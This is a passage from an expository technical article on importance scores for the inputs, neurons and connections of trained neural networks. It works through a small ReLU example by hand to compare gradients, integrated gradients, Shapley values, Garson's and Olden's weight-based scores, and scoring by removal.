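# Importance scores for the connections and neurons of trained neural networks

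## Networks, neurons and what an importance score says

An artificial neural network is a function built from many small arithmetic units, called neurons, that together turn a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. An importance score is a number that measures how much one part of a trained network matters to what the network computes. Most scoring methods rank only the inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a film review, by how far each one raised or lowered the output. The neurons inside the network and the connections that feed them can also be scored, and those scores can differ a good deal from what the input scores suggest.

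### Weights, biases, ReLU and gradients

A neuron takes in several numbers, which are either inputs of the network or outputs of other neurons. It multiplies each by a weight, a fixed number specific to that connection. It then adds up the products and adds another fixed number, the bias. A larger incoming number raises the sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The bias shifts the sum by the same amount whatever comes in, so a neuron with a strongly negative bias needs large incoming numbers to bring the total above zero.

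The neuron then applies an activation function to the sum and passes on the result, its activation. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which equals z when its input z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron whose sum is well below zero is off, and small changes in the sum have no effect downstream. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the inputs. Neurons that are neither inputs nor outputs are called hidden neurons.

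Training sets the weights and biases. A training program usually starts from random values, measures the network's errors on example data as a single number (the loss), and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Importance scores are computed after training, when the weights no longer change.

The following example network has three inputs and two hidden neurons, few enough to work out by hand:

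```
h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + 3·x3 − 3)
y  = h1 − 2·h2
```

The neuron h1 has weights 2 and 1 and no bias, and h2 has weights 1 and 3 and a bias of −3. There is no connection from x3 to h1 or from x2 to h2. At the input (1, 1, 1) the sums are 3 and 1, so h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and y = 3 − 2 = 1. At (0, 0, 0) the sum for h2 is −3, which ReLU turns into 0, and h1 and y are also 0. When the inputs are between 0 and 1, h2 is positive only if both x1 and x3 are positive, because x3 = 1 alone gives a sum of 0 and x1 = 1 alone gives −2.

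The gradient of y with respect to x1 is the rate at which y changes when x1 changes by a tiny amount and the other inputs stay fixed. At (1, 1, 1), raising x1 by 0.01 raises h1 by 0.02 and h2 by 0.01, so y changes by 0.02 − 2 × 0.01 = 0. The chain rule of calculus gives the same answer by multiplying the weights along each route from x1 to y and adding the products, which are 1 × 2 through h1 and −2 × 1 through h2. The gradient is 1 for x2 and −6 for x3. These values hold only near that input. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the neuron h2 is off, and the gradients for x1, x2 and x3 become 2, 1 and 0.

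### Feature, connection and neuron scores

In *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, Leblanc and Germain (2022) computed importance at three levels for the same small network. A feature score belongs to one input of the network, a connection score to the link between one input or neuron and one neuron it feeds, and a neuron score to one hidden neuron. The crudest way to see how the levels differ is to set one part of the example network to zero for the input (1, 1, 1) and recompute y, which was 1.

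| Part set to zero | h1 | h2 | y | Effect of the part on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Connection x1→h1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Connection x1→h2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Connection x3→h2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Neuron h1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | +3 |
| Neuron h2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

By its feature score, x1 is irrelevant, since y is 1 with or without it. The gradient is zero too. The connection scores show that x1 raises y by 2 through h1 and lowers it by 2 through h2, so the two effects cancel. A later change to the network, such as deleting h2, would make x1 influential.

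Neuron scores show that h1 adds 3 to the output y and h2 takes away 2, but not which inputs drive either neuron. Connection scores are not a direct substitute for neuron scores. Each of the two links into h2 scores −2, because cutting either one switches h2 off. Together they total −4, yet h2 as a whole takes only 2 away from y. Whether the scores at one level add up to those at the next depends on how they are computed.

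Scoring neurons has a further advantage in large networks, because a neuron can play the same part in many different inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, scored the filters of an image classifier, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the picture. For each image they found 5 to 10 filters, out of 5,484, that accounted for the classification, and some of these recurred across images with different labels. One responded to glare. Pixel scores could hardly have revealed this, because glare falls on different pixels in different photographs.

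Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea on another image classifier, VGG16, in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They switched off pixels or hidden neurons in order of influence and measured how much the output fell. A single ranking averaged over a whole class of images worked almost as well as a separate ranking for every image when they switched off neurons, but not when they switched off pixels. The experiment covered five randomly chosen classes and one hidden layer, so the evidence is modest, but it fits the glare example.

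### What to fix before computing a score

The numbers in the table depend on decisions that another analyst could have made differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of feature-scoring methods, conclude that no such method is free of assumptions and that a ranking means little unless it is reported with its assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of that disagreement arises because the methods measure different things under the same name. Scoring hidden neurons and connections requires the same decisions as scoring inputs.

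The target is the quantity that the scores explain. On the example network it is y, but it could also be one of several outputs, a difference between two outputs, or the loss on a dataset. Leino and colleagues compared two targets on a photograph of a sports car. When the target was the output for "sports car", the most influential neurons responded to the wheel and the side of the car. When it was the output for "sports car" minus the output for "convertible", the most influential neuron responded to the hard top. The first set of neurons would be a poor explanation of why the network had not chosen "convertible".

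Scores also need a reference (many papers call it the baseline), which is the input or activation that the actual one is compared with. Often it is zero or an average. If the reference for the example network is (1, 1, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0), y is 3 at the reference, so the change to explain is now a fall of 2, and x3 alone is responsible for it. The choice of reference can be quite arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares two equivalent linear models that differ only in how they code gender. With an all-zero reference, the gender feature of the same man scores 0 if the code for men is 0, and −10 if the code for men is 1. An average reference removes that discrepancy, though the average of the gender codes describes nobody in the data.

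Scores may be local, for one input example, or global, summarised over a dataset. At (1, 1, 1) the neuron h2 has a score of −2, while at (1, 1, 0) it is off and scores 0. Averaging over a dataset of just those two examples gives a global score of −1, which summarises the neuron's average effect fairly but describes neither example well.

Importance scores also differ in whether they show the direction of an effect. The two connections from x1 in the table score +2 and −2, which sum to 0 with their signs and to 4 without them. Leblanc and Germain average absolute values over a dataset, which keeps opposite effects from cancelling but no longer shows whether a part raises or lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so using the activation as the score cannot separate neurons that raise the output from neurons that lower it. In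 the example network, h2 has an activation of 1 but lowers y.

Dropping the sign of a score removes its direction and can also hide how much the score depends on the trained weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the pixel scores before and after. For two widely used methods, the ranking by absolute value stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

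The last decision is which unit to score, from a single connection to a whole layer. Scoring h1 and h2 as one block, for instance, gives the block a score of 1 and hides the fact that they work against each other. Dhamdhere and colleagues add up the scores of all the neurons in a filter because those neurons detect the same pattern.

### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Several of the methods for neurons and connections extend two feature scores. Both have a property called completeness, meaning that the scores they give the features add up to the change in the target between the reference and the actual input.

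Integrated gradients respond to a weakness of the plain gradient, which can be zero at the input even though the feature has changed the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x): between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the function is flat. Their method moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that the feature has moved:

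IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the example network, this gives x1, x2 and x3 scores of 1.5, 1 and −1.5, which sum to 1. The neuron h2 is active only in the last quarter of the path, so x1 gains 2 through h1 and loses a quarter of 2, or 0.5, through h2.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Chen and colleagues explain them with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up: each employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins, taken over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. With features as the employees, and v(S) as the target when only the features in the set S have their actual values, the score of feature i among d features is

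φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several existing feature scores under this scheme and named it SHAP. With absent features set to 0, the Shapley values on the example network are 1, 1 and −1. The value for x1 is 1 because x1 adds 2 when it arrives before x3 and nothing when it arrives after, and the two cases are equally common.

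The two methods give x1 different scores, even though they use the same network, input and reference and their scores have the same total. The arithmetic is correct in both. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar difference for the function min(x1, x2) and thought that preferring one result to the other was somewhat subjective.

### Explaining a finished model or reading a simple one

Importance scores are mostly a form of post-hoc explanation. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes the usual distinction between post-hoc methods, which analyze an existing model, and intrinsic interpretability, which comes from the model's design. The example network is intrinsically interpretable because its three lines of arithmetic describe it completely, which makes it useful for checking scores.

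Some useful networks are simple enough that a reader can work out their predictions by hand. Leblanc and Germain trained a network on housing data, using step functions in place of ReLU. The trained network had five hidden neurons and used three of the eight available features. It predicts the price of a house, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, by starting from 1.00 and adding a fixed amount for every threshold passed, such as 1.27 if the block's median income is above about $65,000.

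Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models of this kind instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of Rudin's main reasons is that an explanation may match a model's predictions without matching its computation. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. If both correlate with race, a second, simpler model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone, and would wrongly explain them by a variable that the original never used. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

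The objection applies most strongly to explanations that are themselves separate models. Scores for neurons and connections usually come from the network's own weights and activations, so they refer to parts that exist, though they can still misstate how much those parts matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that weights words against one another. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, treats interpretability and explainability as complementary, and the housing network is an example. Its equation shows what it does, and importance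 scores show which of its features and neurons matter most across the data.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Importance scores are faithful to the extent that they match the effects of changing the scored parts. A score of −2 for h2 is faithful in this sense because setting h2 to zero raises y by exactly 2. Using h2's activation of +1 as its score would get both the size and the direction of the effect wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adopts a similar definition, in which scores must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance. It also requires that the interventions be of a kind the model was trained to handle, since otherwise the scores depend on how the network behaves in states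 that training never prepared it for.

An explanation that looks right is no evidence that it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model works. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because if they already knew how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation.

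Adebayo and colleagues showed that pictures of importance scores can look sensible and still mislead. Guided backpropagation, a popular method for scoring pixels, produced practically the same pictures however many layers of the network the researchers filled with random weights. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar pictures. Viewers found the pictures sensible because they traced the object's outline, which comes from the photograph.

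The problem extends beyond pixels, and looking inside the network does not by itself prevent it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper collects reports in which feature scores, and methods that examine or alter hidden neurons, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its own demonstration, a simple classifier given the activations of an untrained language model distinguished positive from negative film reviews with better than trivial accuracy.

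Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. They would judge an explanation by whether it is faithful enough for its intended use. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring the degree of faithfulness an open problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The example network can produce such a conflict. Setting x1 to zero at (1, 1, 1) leaves y unchanged, so the Shapley value of 1 is closer to the observed effect than the 1.5 from integrated gradients. Setting x1 to 1 at (0, 0, 0) raises y by 2, so 1.5 is closer.

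## Scores read from the weights

The importance scores that take the least compute use only the trained weights. They can be calculated without data or running the network, so they are global scores, meaning each part gets one number whatever the input. The calculation leaves out the biases, activation functions and inputs, all of which affect what the example network does.

### Weight magnitude

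The simplest score for a connection is the absolute value of its weight. In the example network, x3→h2 scores highest with 3, x1→h1 and h2→y score 2 each, and the other three connections score 1 each. The idea is that a larger weight passes on more of any change in the incoming number, which is correct for a single weighted sum whose inputs vary over similar ranges. Engineers rely on the same idea when they shrink networks by deleting the smallest weights, which is called pruning.

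Biases and ReLU make the ranking unreliable even in a network this small. The weight of x3→h2 is three times that of x1→h2, but at (1, 1, 1) cutting either connection has the same effect on y. Scoring whole neurons by adding up weight magnitudes works no better. The incoming weights total 3 for h1 and 4 for h2, and the outgoing weights are 1 and 2, so h2 ranks first by either measure. But setting h1 to zero changes y by 3, while setting h2 to zero changes it by 2.

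Magnitudes also depend on the units of the inputs. If someone recorded x3 in units a tenth of the size, its values would be ten times as large, and a weight of 0.3 would have the same effect as a weight of 3 does now. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022), which describes an R package, advises normalising the inputs before computing gradients, because gradients also depend on the inputs' units. The advice applies to every score read from the weights.

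### Garson's algorithm

G. D. Garson published a more elaborate score in 1991 for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It divides each hidden neuron among the inputs that feed it. Most software follows a version that A. T. C. Goh set out in 1995. With wᵢⱼ as the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and vⱼ as the weight from that neuron to the output, the steps are:

1. For each route from an input through a hidden neuron to the output, multiply the absolute values of the two weights: cᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| · |vⱼ|.
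2. Divide each product by the total for its hidden neuron, which gives the input's share of that neuron: rᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cₖⱼ.
3. Add up each input's shares over all hidden neurons, and divide by the grand total so that the scores sum to 100%.

| Input | Product through h1 | Share of h1 | Product through h2 | Share of h2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2/3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1/4 | 45.8% |
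| x2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3/4 | 37.5% |

The output weights have no influence on these percentages. Every product in the total for neuron j contains the same factor |vⱼ|, so the division in step 2 removes it:

rᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| · |vⱼ| / Σₖ (|wₖⱼ| · |vⱼ|) = |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

A neuron with almost no effect on the output therefore counts as much as any other. Suppose the weight from h2 to y were −0.001 instead of −2. The output would be almost equal to h1, and x3 would hardly matter because it reaches y only through h2. Garson's algorithm would still give x3 a score of 37.5%. If the weight were exactly zero, step 2 would divide zero by zero.

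Published work uses several formulas under Garson's name. The output weights cancel in the R function garson(), whose source file, *R/NeuralNetTools_gar.R*, multiplies by them and then divides them out. They also cancel in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), a study of radon levels in an underground laboratory, and in Kingston, Maier and Lambert's *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* omits the output weights, which has the same effect.

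Other papers compute the shares from the incoming weights alone and then multiply them by |vⱼ|, which keeps the output weights in the result. Kumar and Ravi (2022), in *Explainable Deep Belief Network based Auto encoder using novel Extended Garson Algorithm*, present this as Garson's basic algorithm, and *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* calls it the Garson equation. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* treats it as a modification and lists the missing output weights among the faults of the original. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* gives another formula, with squared weights and a sign function.

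The choice of formula can change the ranking. On the example network, the version that keeps the output weights gives x1 a score of 38.9%, x2 11.1% and x3 50.0%, so x3 overtakes x1. If a paper reports "Garson importance" without a formula, readers cannot tell which version it used.

Kingston and colleagues also adapted the algorithm to score hidden neurons. They divide each product from step 1 by the total for its input instead of the total for its neuron, then add up each neuron's results over the inputs. The products for x1 are 2 through h1 and 2 through h2, so x1 counts half towards each neuron, while x2 counts fully towards h1 and x3 fully towards h2. Both neurons score 50%. The output weights do not cancel here, because the method compares products from different neurons.

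All these versions use absolute values, so an input's opposite effects add up instead of offsetting each other. Kingston and colleagues point out that when an input raises the output through one neuron and lowers it through another, it should lose importance, but Garson's algorithm gives it more. In the example network, x1 is such an input, and the usual form of the algorithm ranks it first.

### Olden's connection weights

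The ecologist Julian Olden and colleagues proposed keeping the signs and skipping the division. The score of an input is the sum, over all hidden neurons, of the products of the raw weights:

Oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ

For x1 this gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, for x2 it gives 1 × 1 = 1, and for x3 it gives 3 × (−2) = −6. The separate products can be used as connection scores: +2 for x1→h1, −2 for x1→h2, +1 for x2→h1 and −6 for x3→h2. At (1, 1, 1), the first three scores equal the effects on y of cutting those connections one at a time. The effect of cutting x3→h2 is only −2, because h2 cannot fall below zero.

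Olden's scores are the same as the gradient at (1, 1, 1). They equal the gradient at any input where every ReLU neuron is on, because ReLU then passes its input through unchanged. If the activation functions are linear, the scores equal the gradient at every input. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* makes this point for a two-layer network with linear activations, whose products of weights are the coefficients of a linear model.

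The Olden score counts the products of weights along paths through a neuron even when the neuron is off and those paths have no effect on the output. At the input (1, 1, 0), h2 is off and y is 3. Setting x1 to 0 lowers y to 1, a drop of two thirds, although x1 has an Olden score of zero. The score of x3 is −6, but raising x3 from 0 to 0.6 does not change y. The same problem occurs in the smaller network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the absolute value of x. Its output is completely determined by x, yet the Olden score of x is 1 − 1 = 0.

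### Rescaling a neuron

Two ReLU networks with different weights can compute the same function. Multiplying the incoming weights of h1 (and its bias, if it had one) by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 then restores the original y for every input. A score that changes under this rescaling depends on something that doesn't affect what the network computes.

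| Score for x1, x2, x3 | Original weights | After rescaling h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of outgoing weight magnitudes | 3, 1, 3 | 21, 10, 3 |
| Garson, output weights cancel | 45.8%, 16.7%, 37.5% | 45.8%, 16.7%, 37.5% |
| Garson, output weights kept | 38.9%, 11.1%, 50.0% | 27.0%, 1.6%, 71.4% |
| Olden | 0, 1, −6 | 0, 1, −6 |

Scoring by magnitude fails badly, moving x2 from last place to second, ahead of x3. The version of Garson's algorithm that keeps the output weights, which looked like the repair, also fails. It divides out the size of the incoming weights but not that of the outgoing weight, so the factor of 10 remains in the outgoing weight. Olden's products are unaffected because 20 × 0.1 equals 2 × 1. The usual form of Garson's algorithm is also unaffected, but only because it ignores the output weights.

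A score must at least be stable under rescaling, but a score that meets this requirement can still depend on irrelevant weights. For example, adding a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x2 − 100), with an output weight of 50 to the example network doesn't change y for inputs between 0 and 1, because the neuron never switches on. But the Olden score of x2 rises from 1 to 51, and the usual form of Garson's algorithm now ranks x2 first, with 44.4%.

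Networks with S-shaped activation functions, which were common when Garson and Olden devised their scores, do not allow this kind of rescaling. A related difficulty is that a large incoming weight can push a neuron in such a network to the flat end of its curve, where further changes in the input have little effect.

### Tests on data with known importance

The main evidence for Olden's score is a simulation. An earlier paper had compared eight methods on real ecological data, where nobody knew the true importance of the variables. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, generated artificial data from known relationships, trained networks on the data and checked how well each method recovered the correct ranking. Olden's score reached an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the other methods averaged between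 0.28 and 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the variables correctly. Garson's algorithm, the most widely used method in ecology at the time, did worst.

This is good evidence against using Garson's algorithm to find out which variables matter in data of that kind. It is weaker evidence about how well the scores describe the networks, because the simulation fixes how the data arise, not how a trained network computes its output. A network might predict well by computing its output in an unexpected way, and a score that described that computation accurately would then count as wrong. A score might also match the known ranking because it suits simple relationships, yet fail on a network that has learned more complicated ones. For example, if the output depends on the absolute value or the square of a variable, positive and negative products of weights can cancel,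 as they do for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Kingston and colleagues tested whether a network's weights show how its data were generated. They created a time series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus random noise. A network given only those three inputs, with no hidden neurons, had connection weights of 0.315, −0.680 and −0.555, close to the true coefficients. Another network, with 15 inputs and two hidden neurons, fitted the data about as well, with a typical error of 0.542 against 0.544 for the small one. But its largest Olden scores, 3.50 and 3.53, belonged to the values 12 and 13 steps earlier, which were not in the formula that generated the series.

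Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship, and that the weights revealed a fault the error figure missed. But they also report that the two networks' outputs almost coincided when plotted. If a rise of 1 in an irrelevant input really moved the forecast by 3.5, the outputs should have differed widely. It seems more likely that the activation functions flattened most of this effect, in which case the connection weights exaggerated the larger network's error.

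Kingston and colleagues identified irrelevant inputs with a randomisation test that Olden and Donald Jackson had introduced in 2002. The test shuffles the target values so that no real relationship remains, retrains the network many times, and records the scores that arise by chance. Kingston and colleagues kept an input only if its score exceeded 95% of the chance scores, and repeated the procedure after each round of deletions. The procedure eventually found the three correct inputs and removed all the hidden neurons, which was right for a linear series. However, it requires a great deal of retraining, which removes the main advantage of a weight-only score.

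Pizarroso and colleagues later reported that Olden's scores depend heavily on the number of hidden neurons and on the random starting weights. For comparison, they tested gradient scores on networks with 1, 10 and 20 hidden neurons, training 50 networks of each size from different starting weights. Once the networks had enough neurons to predict well, the gradient scores hardly varied. The output in that test was the square of one variable minus half of another, plus a little noise. A single signed number can't describe a variable like the squared one, whose gradient averaged close to 0 but varied more than any other variable's, with a standard deviation of 1.95.

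The methods agreed better on a standard dataset of iris flowers. The average gradients resembled Olden's scores, and the size of the gradients, ignoring sign, resembled Garson's. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, proposed randomising the inputs one after another instead of reading scores from the weights.

### Networks with several hidden layers

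Garson's algorithm does not extend directly to deeper networks, and the R function stops with an error if it meets more than one hidden layer. Olden's products extend easily. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) gives a rule that works backwards from the output, with Rⱼ as the score of neuron j in the layer above:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · Rⱼ

Starting from a score of 1 for the output y, this gives h1 a score of 1 and h2 a score of −2, and then gives the inputs scores of 0, 1 and −6. Each input's score is the sum of the weight products along every route from that input to the output. The neuron scores are effects per unit of activation, so they don't measure how active a neuron is. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* warns against comparing such scores between models, because their units come from each network's own weights.

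Ignoring the activation functions is a more serious problem in deeper networks. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that scores based on weight magnitude are unlikely to work well in deep networks, because the outgoing weights of an inactive neuron do not reflect its importance. The same objection applies to Olden's products, which are computed as if every neuron along a route were active, since a longer route has more neurons that may be inactive.

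Kumar and Ravi extended Garson's algorithm instead. In each layer, they divide the absolute value of each weight entering a neuron by the sum of those values. They multiply the resulting tables of shares together, layer by layer, and add up the shares of each input. On the example network this gives 38.9%, 11.1% and 50.0%, the same as Garson's algorithm with the output weights kept. Rescaling a neuron therefore changes these scores too.

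Kumar and Ravi's evidence is indirect. They applied the method to auto-encoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own inputs, and used the highest-scoring features to train separate prediction models. These features gave significantly better results than features chosen by the Wald chi-square test, a standard statistical method, on 2 of 4 classification datasets and 2 of 5 regression datasets. This tests whether the scores help to select useful features, which they may do without describing the auto-encoder correctly.

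### Explaining a single prediction

A weight-only score can become local if the calculation also uses the input. The simplest way, which the innsight paper describes, is to multiply each Olden score by the value of its feature. At (1, 1, 1) the scores stay at 0, 1 and −6, which sum to −5, while y is 1. The difference of 6 is h2's bias of −3 multiplied by the output weight of −2.

*A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) also accounts for the activation functions. The method computes a transformation rate for each neuron, which is its output divided by its weighted sum. It multiplies each product of an incoming weight and its input by that rate, so that each input receives a portion of the neuron's output. It then passes these portions through the next layer in the same way. If a weighted sum is zero, Oh sets the rate to zero.

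This method's scores on the example network depend on how the bias is treated, and Oh's formulas contain no biases. If the weighted sum of h2 leaves the bias out, it is 1 + 3 = 4, the neuron's output is 1 and the rate is 1/4. The scores for x1, x2 and x3 are then 1.5, 1 and −1.5, which sum to y and match those from integrated gradients with a zero reference. If the weighted sum includes the bias, the rate is 1 and the scores are again 0, 1 and −6. Leaving the bias out restores completeness in this case, but it can produce huge scores elsewhere. For example, a neuron with a bias of 1 and a weighted sum of 0.01 would have a rate of 101.

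Oh's main example is a network that predicts house prices in Boston. For one house it predicts about $29,060, and the scores sum to that figure. The number of rooms adds $71,670, the ratio of pupils to teachers subtracts $24,980, and the share of low-status residents, 7.53%, subtracts $8,560. In SHAP, the same 7.53% share adds $2,140. The two methods probably disagree because they use different reference points. SHAP compares the house with the average prediction, and 7.53% is low for the dataset, so it raises the price. Oh's method compares the share with zero, so any positive share lowers the price.

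Oh rightly cautions that the two sets of numbers mean different things. The method is fast and always gives the same answer for the same network and input. It is unclear whether it is more faithful than SHAP or LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one prediction), because Oh compares them only by displaying their plots and does not measure which scores best predict the effect of changing a feature.

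To explain other kinds of model, Oh also proposes training a network to imitate them. In a test with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the forest's. Rudin's objection to separate explanatory models applies to this method, however closely the predictions agree.

### Large weights in image classifiers

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether large weights are the important ones in LeNet-5, a small image classifier, and in two larger ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Their paper, *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, so the results concern connections and not neurons in the usual sense.

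One experiment set the weights to zero one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on test images. It then compared the 10% of weights whose removal reduced accuracy most with the 10% that had the largest magnitudes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two sets overlapped by slightly more than 25%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The overlap reached 42% for LeNet trained on charts of futures prices, but that network was right only about 55% of the time.

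Magnitude carries some information about importance, but far less than a ranking by magnitude suggests. The true overlap may be higher than measured, because accuracy changes only when the answer for an image switches between right and wrong, and the test set had 6,000 images. Most single weights in a large network affect few answers or none, so their order is largely noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the overlap most reliable for LeNet.

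They also altered groups of weights at once. Adding the same small amount to the largest tenth of the weights in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. Multiplying the largest tenth instead lowered accuracy by 74 points, but this comparison is unfair because multiplication changes large weights more than small ones. On Mini-ImageNet, a second set of photographs, subtracting a constant from the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 16 points, while doing the same to any one of three groups of much smaller weights lowered it by 21. Results like this appeared only for some datasets and operations, and Chen and colleagues do not treat them as established.

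In a further experiment, they set groups of weights to zero and kept them there while retraining the rest of the network. With the weights ranked by size, both ResNets recovered on CIFAR-10 after losing any tenth except the largest. After losing the largest tenth, they stayed at about 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. Dividing that tenth more finely showed that the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost fully after losing other large weights.

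This experiment measures how replaceable a weight is, not how much it contributed to the original predictions, because retraining can make up for the loss of a weight that mattered to the trained network. Chen and colleagues add that removing a tenth also reduces the network's capacity, and they give no estimates of random variation. Ranking all of a network's weights together is another problem, because rescaling a ReLU neuron could move its incoming weights into or out of the top 0.1% without changing any predictions.

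### When to start with the weights

A weight-only score is a reasonable first look at a small network with one hidden layer and relationships that mostly go in one direction, when running the network takes a lot of computation or the data are unavailable. In speed tests by Pizarroso and colleagues, the R functions for Garson's and Olden's scores were the fastest of those compared, because they need only the weight tables. Of these scores, Olden's products are the best choice because they keep the sign, don't change under rescaling, and have done better on simulated data.

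The inputs should be on a common scale before training. It also helps to list the product for each route before adding them up, because a total of zero needs a closer look if it comes from +2 and −2, but probably not if it comes from two tiny products. Training the network several times from different starting weights shows whether the ranking is stable. If data are available, running them through the network once finds the neurons that never switch on, whose products should be left out.

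With these precautions, the products can help choose which connections to cut first in a removal test. They are not enough to justify discarding an input, and x1, with its score of 0, is a counterexample.

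## Scores from removing neurons and connections

A more direct way to score part of a network is to remove it, run the network again and see how much the target changes. Unlike a weight-only score, this score reflects the biases, the activation functions and the input. However, this method takes far more computation, and the score depends on what replaces the removed part.

### The procedure

1. Choose the target and one or more input examples, and record the target for the intact network.
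2. Replace one neuron's activation, or the number that one connection delivers, with a stand-in such as zero. Recompute everything downstream.
3. Record the change in the target, restore the part and move on to the next one.

If the target is an output y, the score is y before removal minus y after removal, so a positive score means the part raised y. For a loss, researchers usually subtract the other way round, so that a positive score still marks a useful part. *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988) defined a neuron's relevance this way, as the network's error without the neuron minus its error with it.

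A neuron with large outgoing weights is not always relevant, because the weights may cancel out or lead to neurons that have little influence themselves. In one test, the first of four inputs predicted the output perfectly, and the other three had correlations with it of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The trained weights (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01) decreased in the same order as the correlations, although the network needed only the first input. Scoring the inputs by removal gave the first a score of 5.36 and the others almost 0.

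Removing a connection affects only one route. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) defines it as computing the receiving neuron as if the source were zero (or at its average), while the source's other connections carry on as before. Without x1→h2, for instance, h2 becomes ReLU(0 + 3 − 3) = 0, but h1 still receives x1 = 1. With zero as the stand-in, the example network has these scores at (1, 1, 1):

| Neuron | Score of the neuron | Scores of its incoming connections | Sum of those connections |
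|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | +3 | x1→h1: +2, x2→h1: +1 | +3 |
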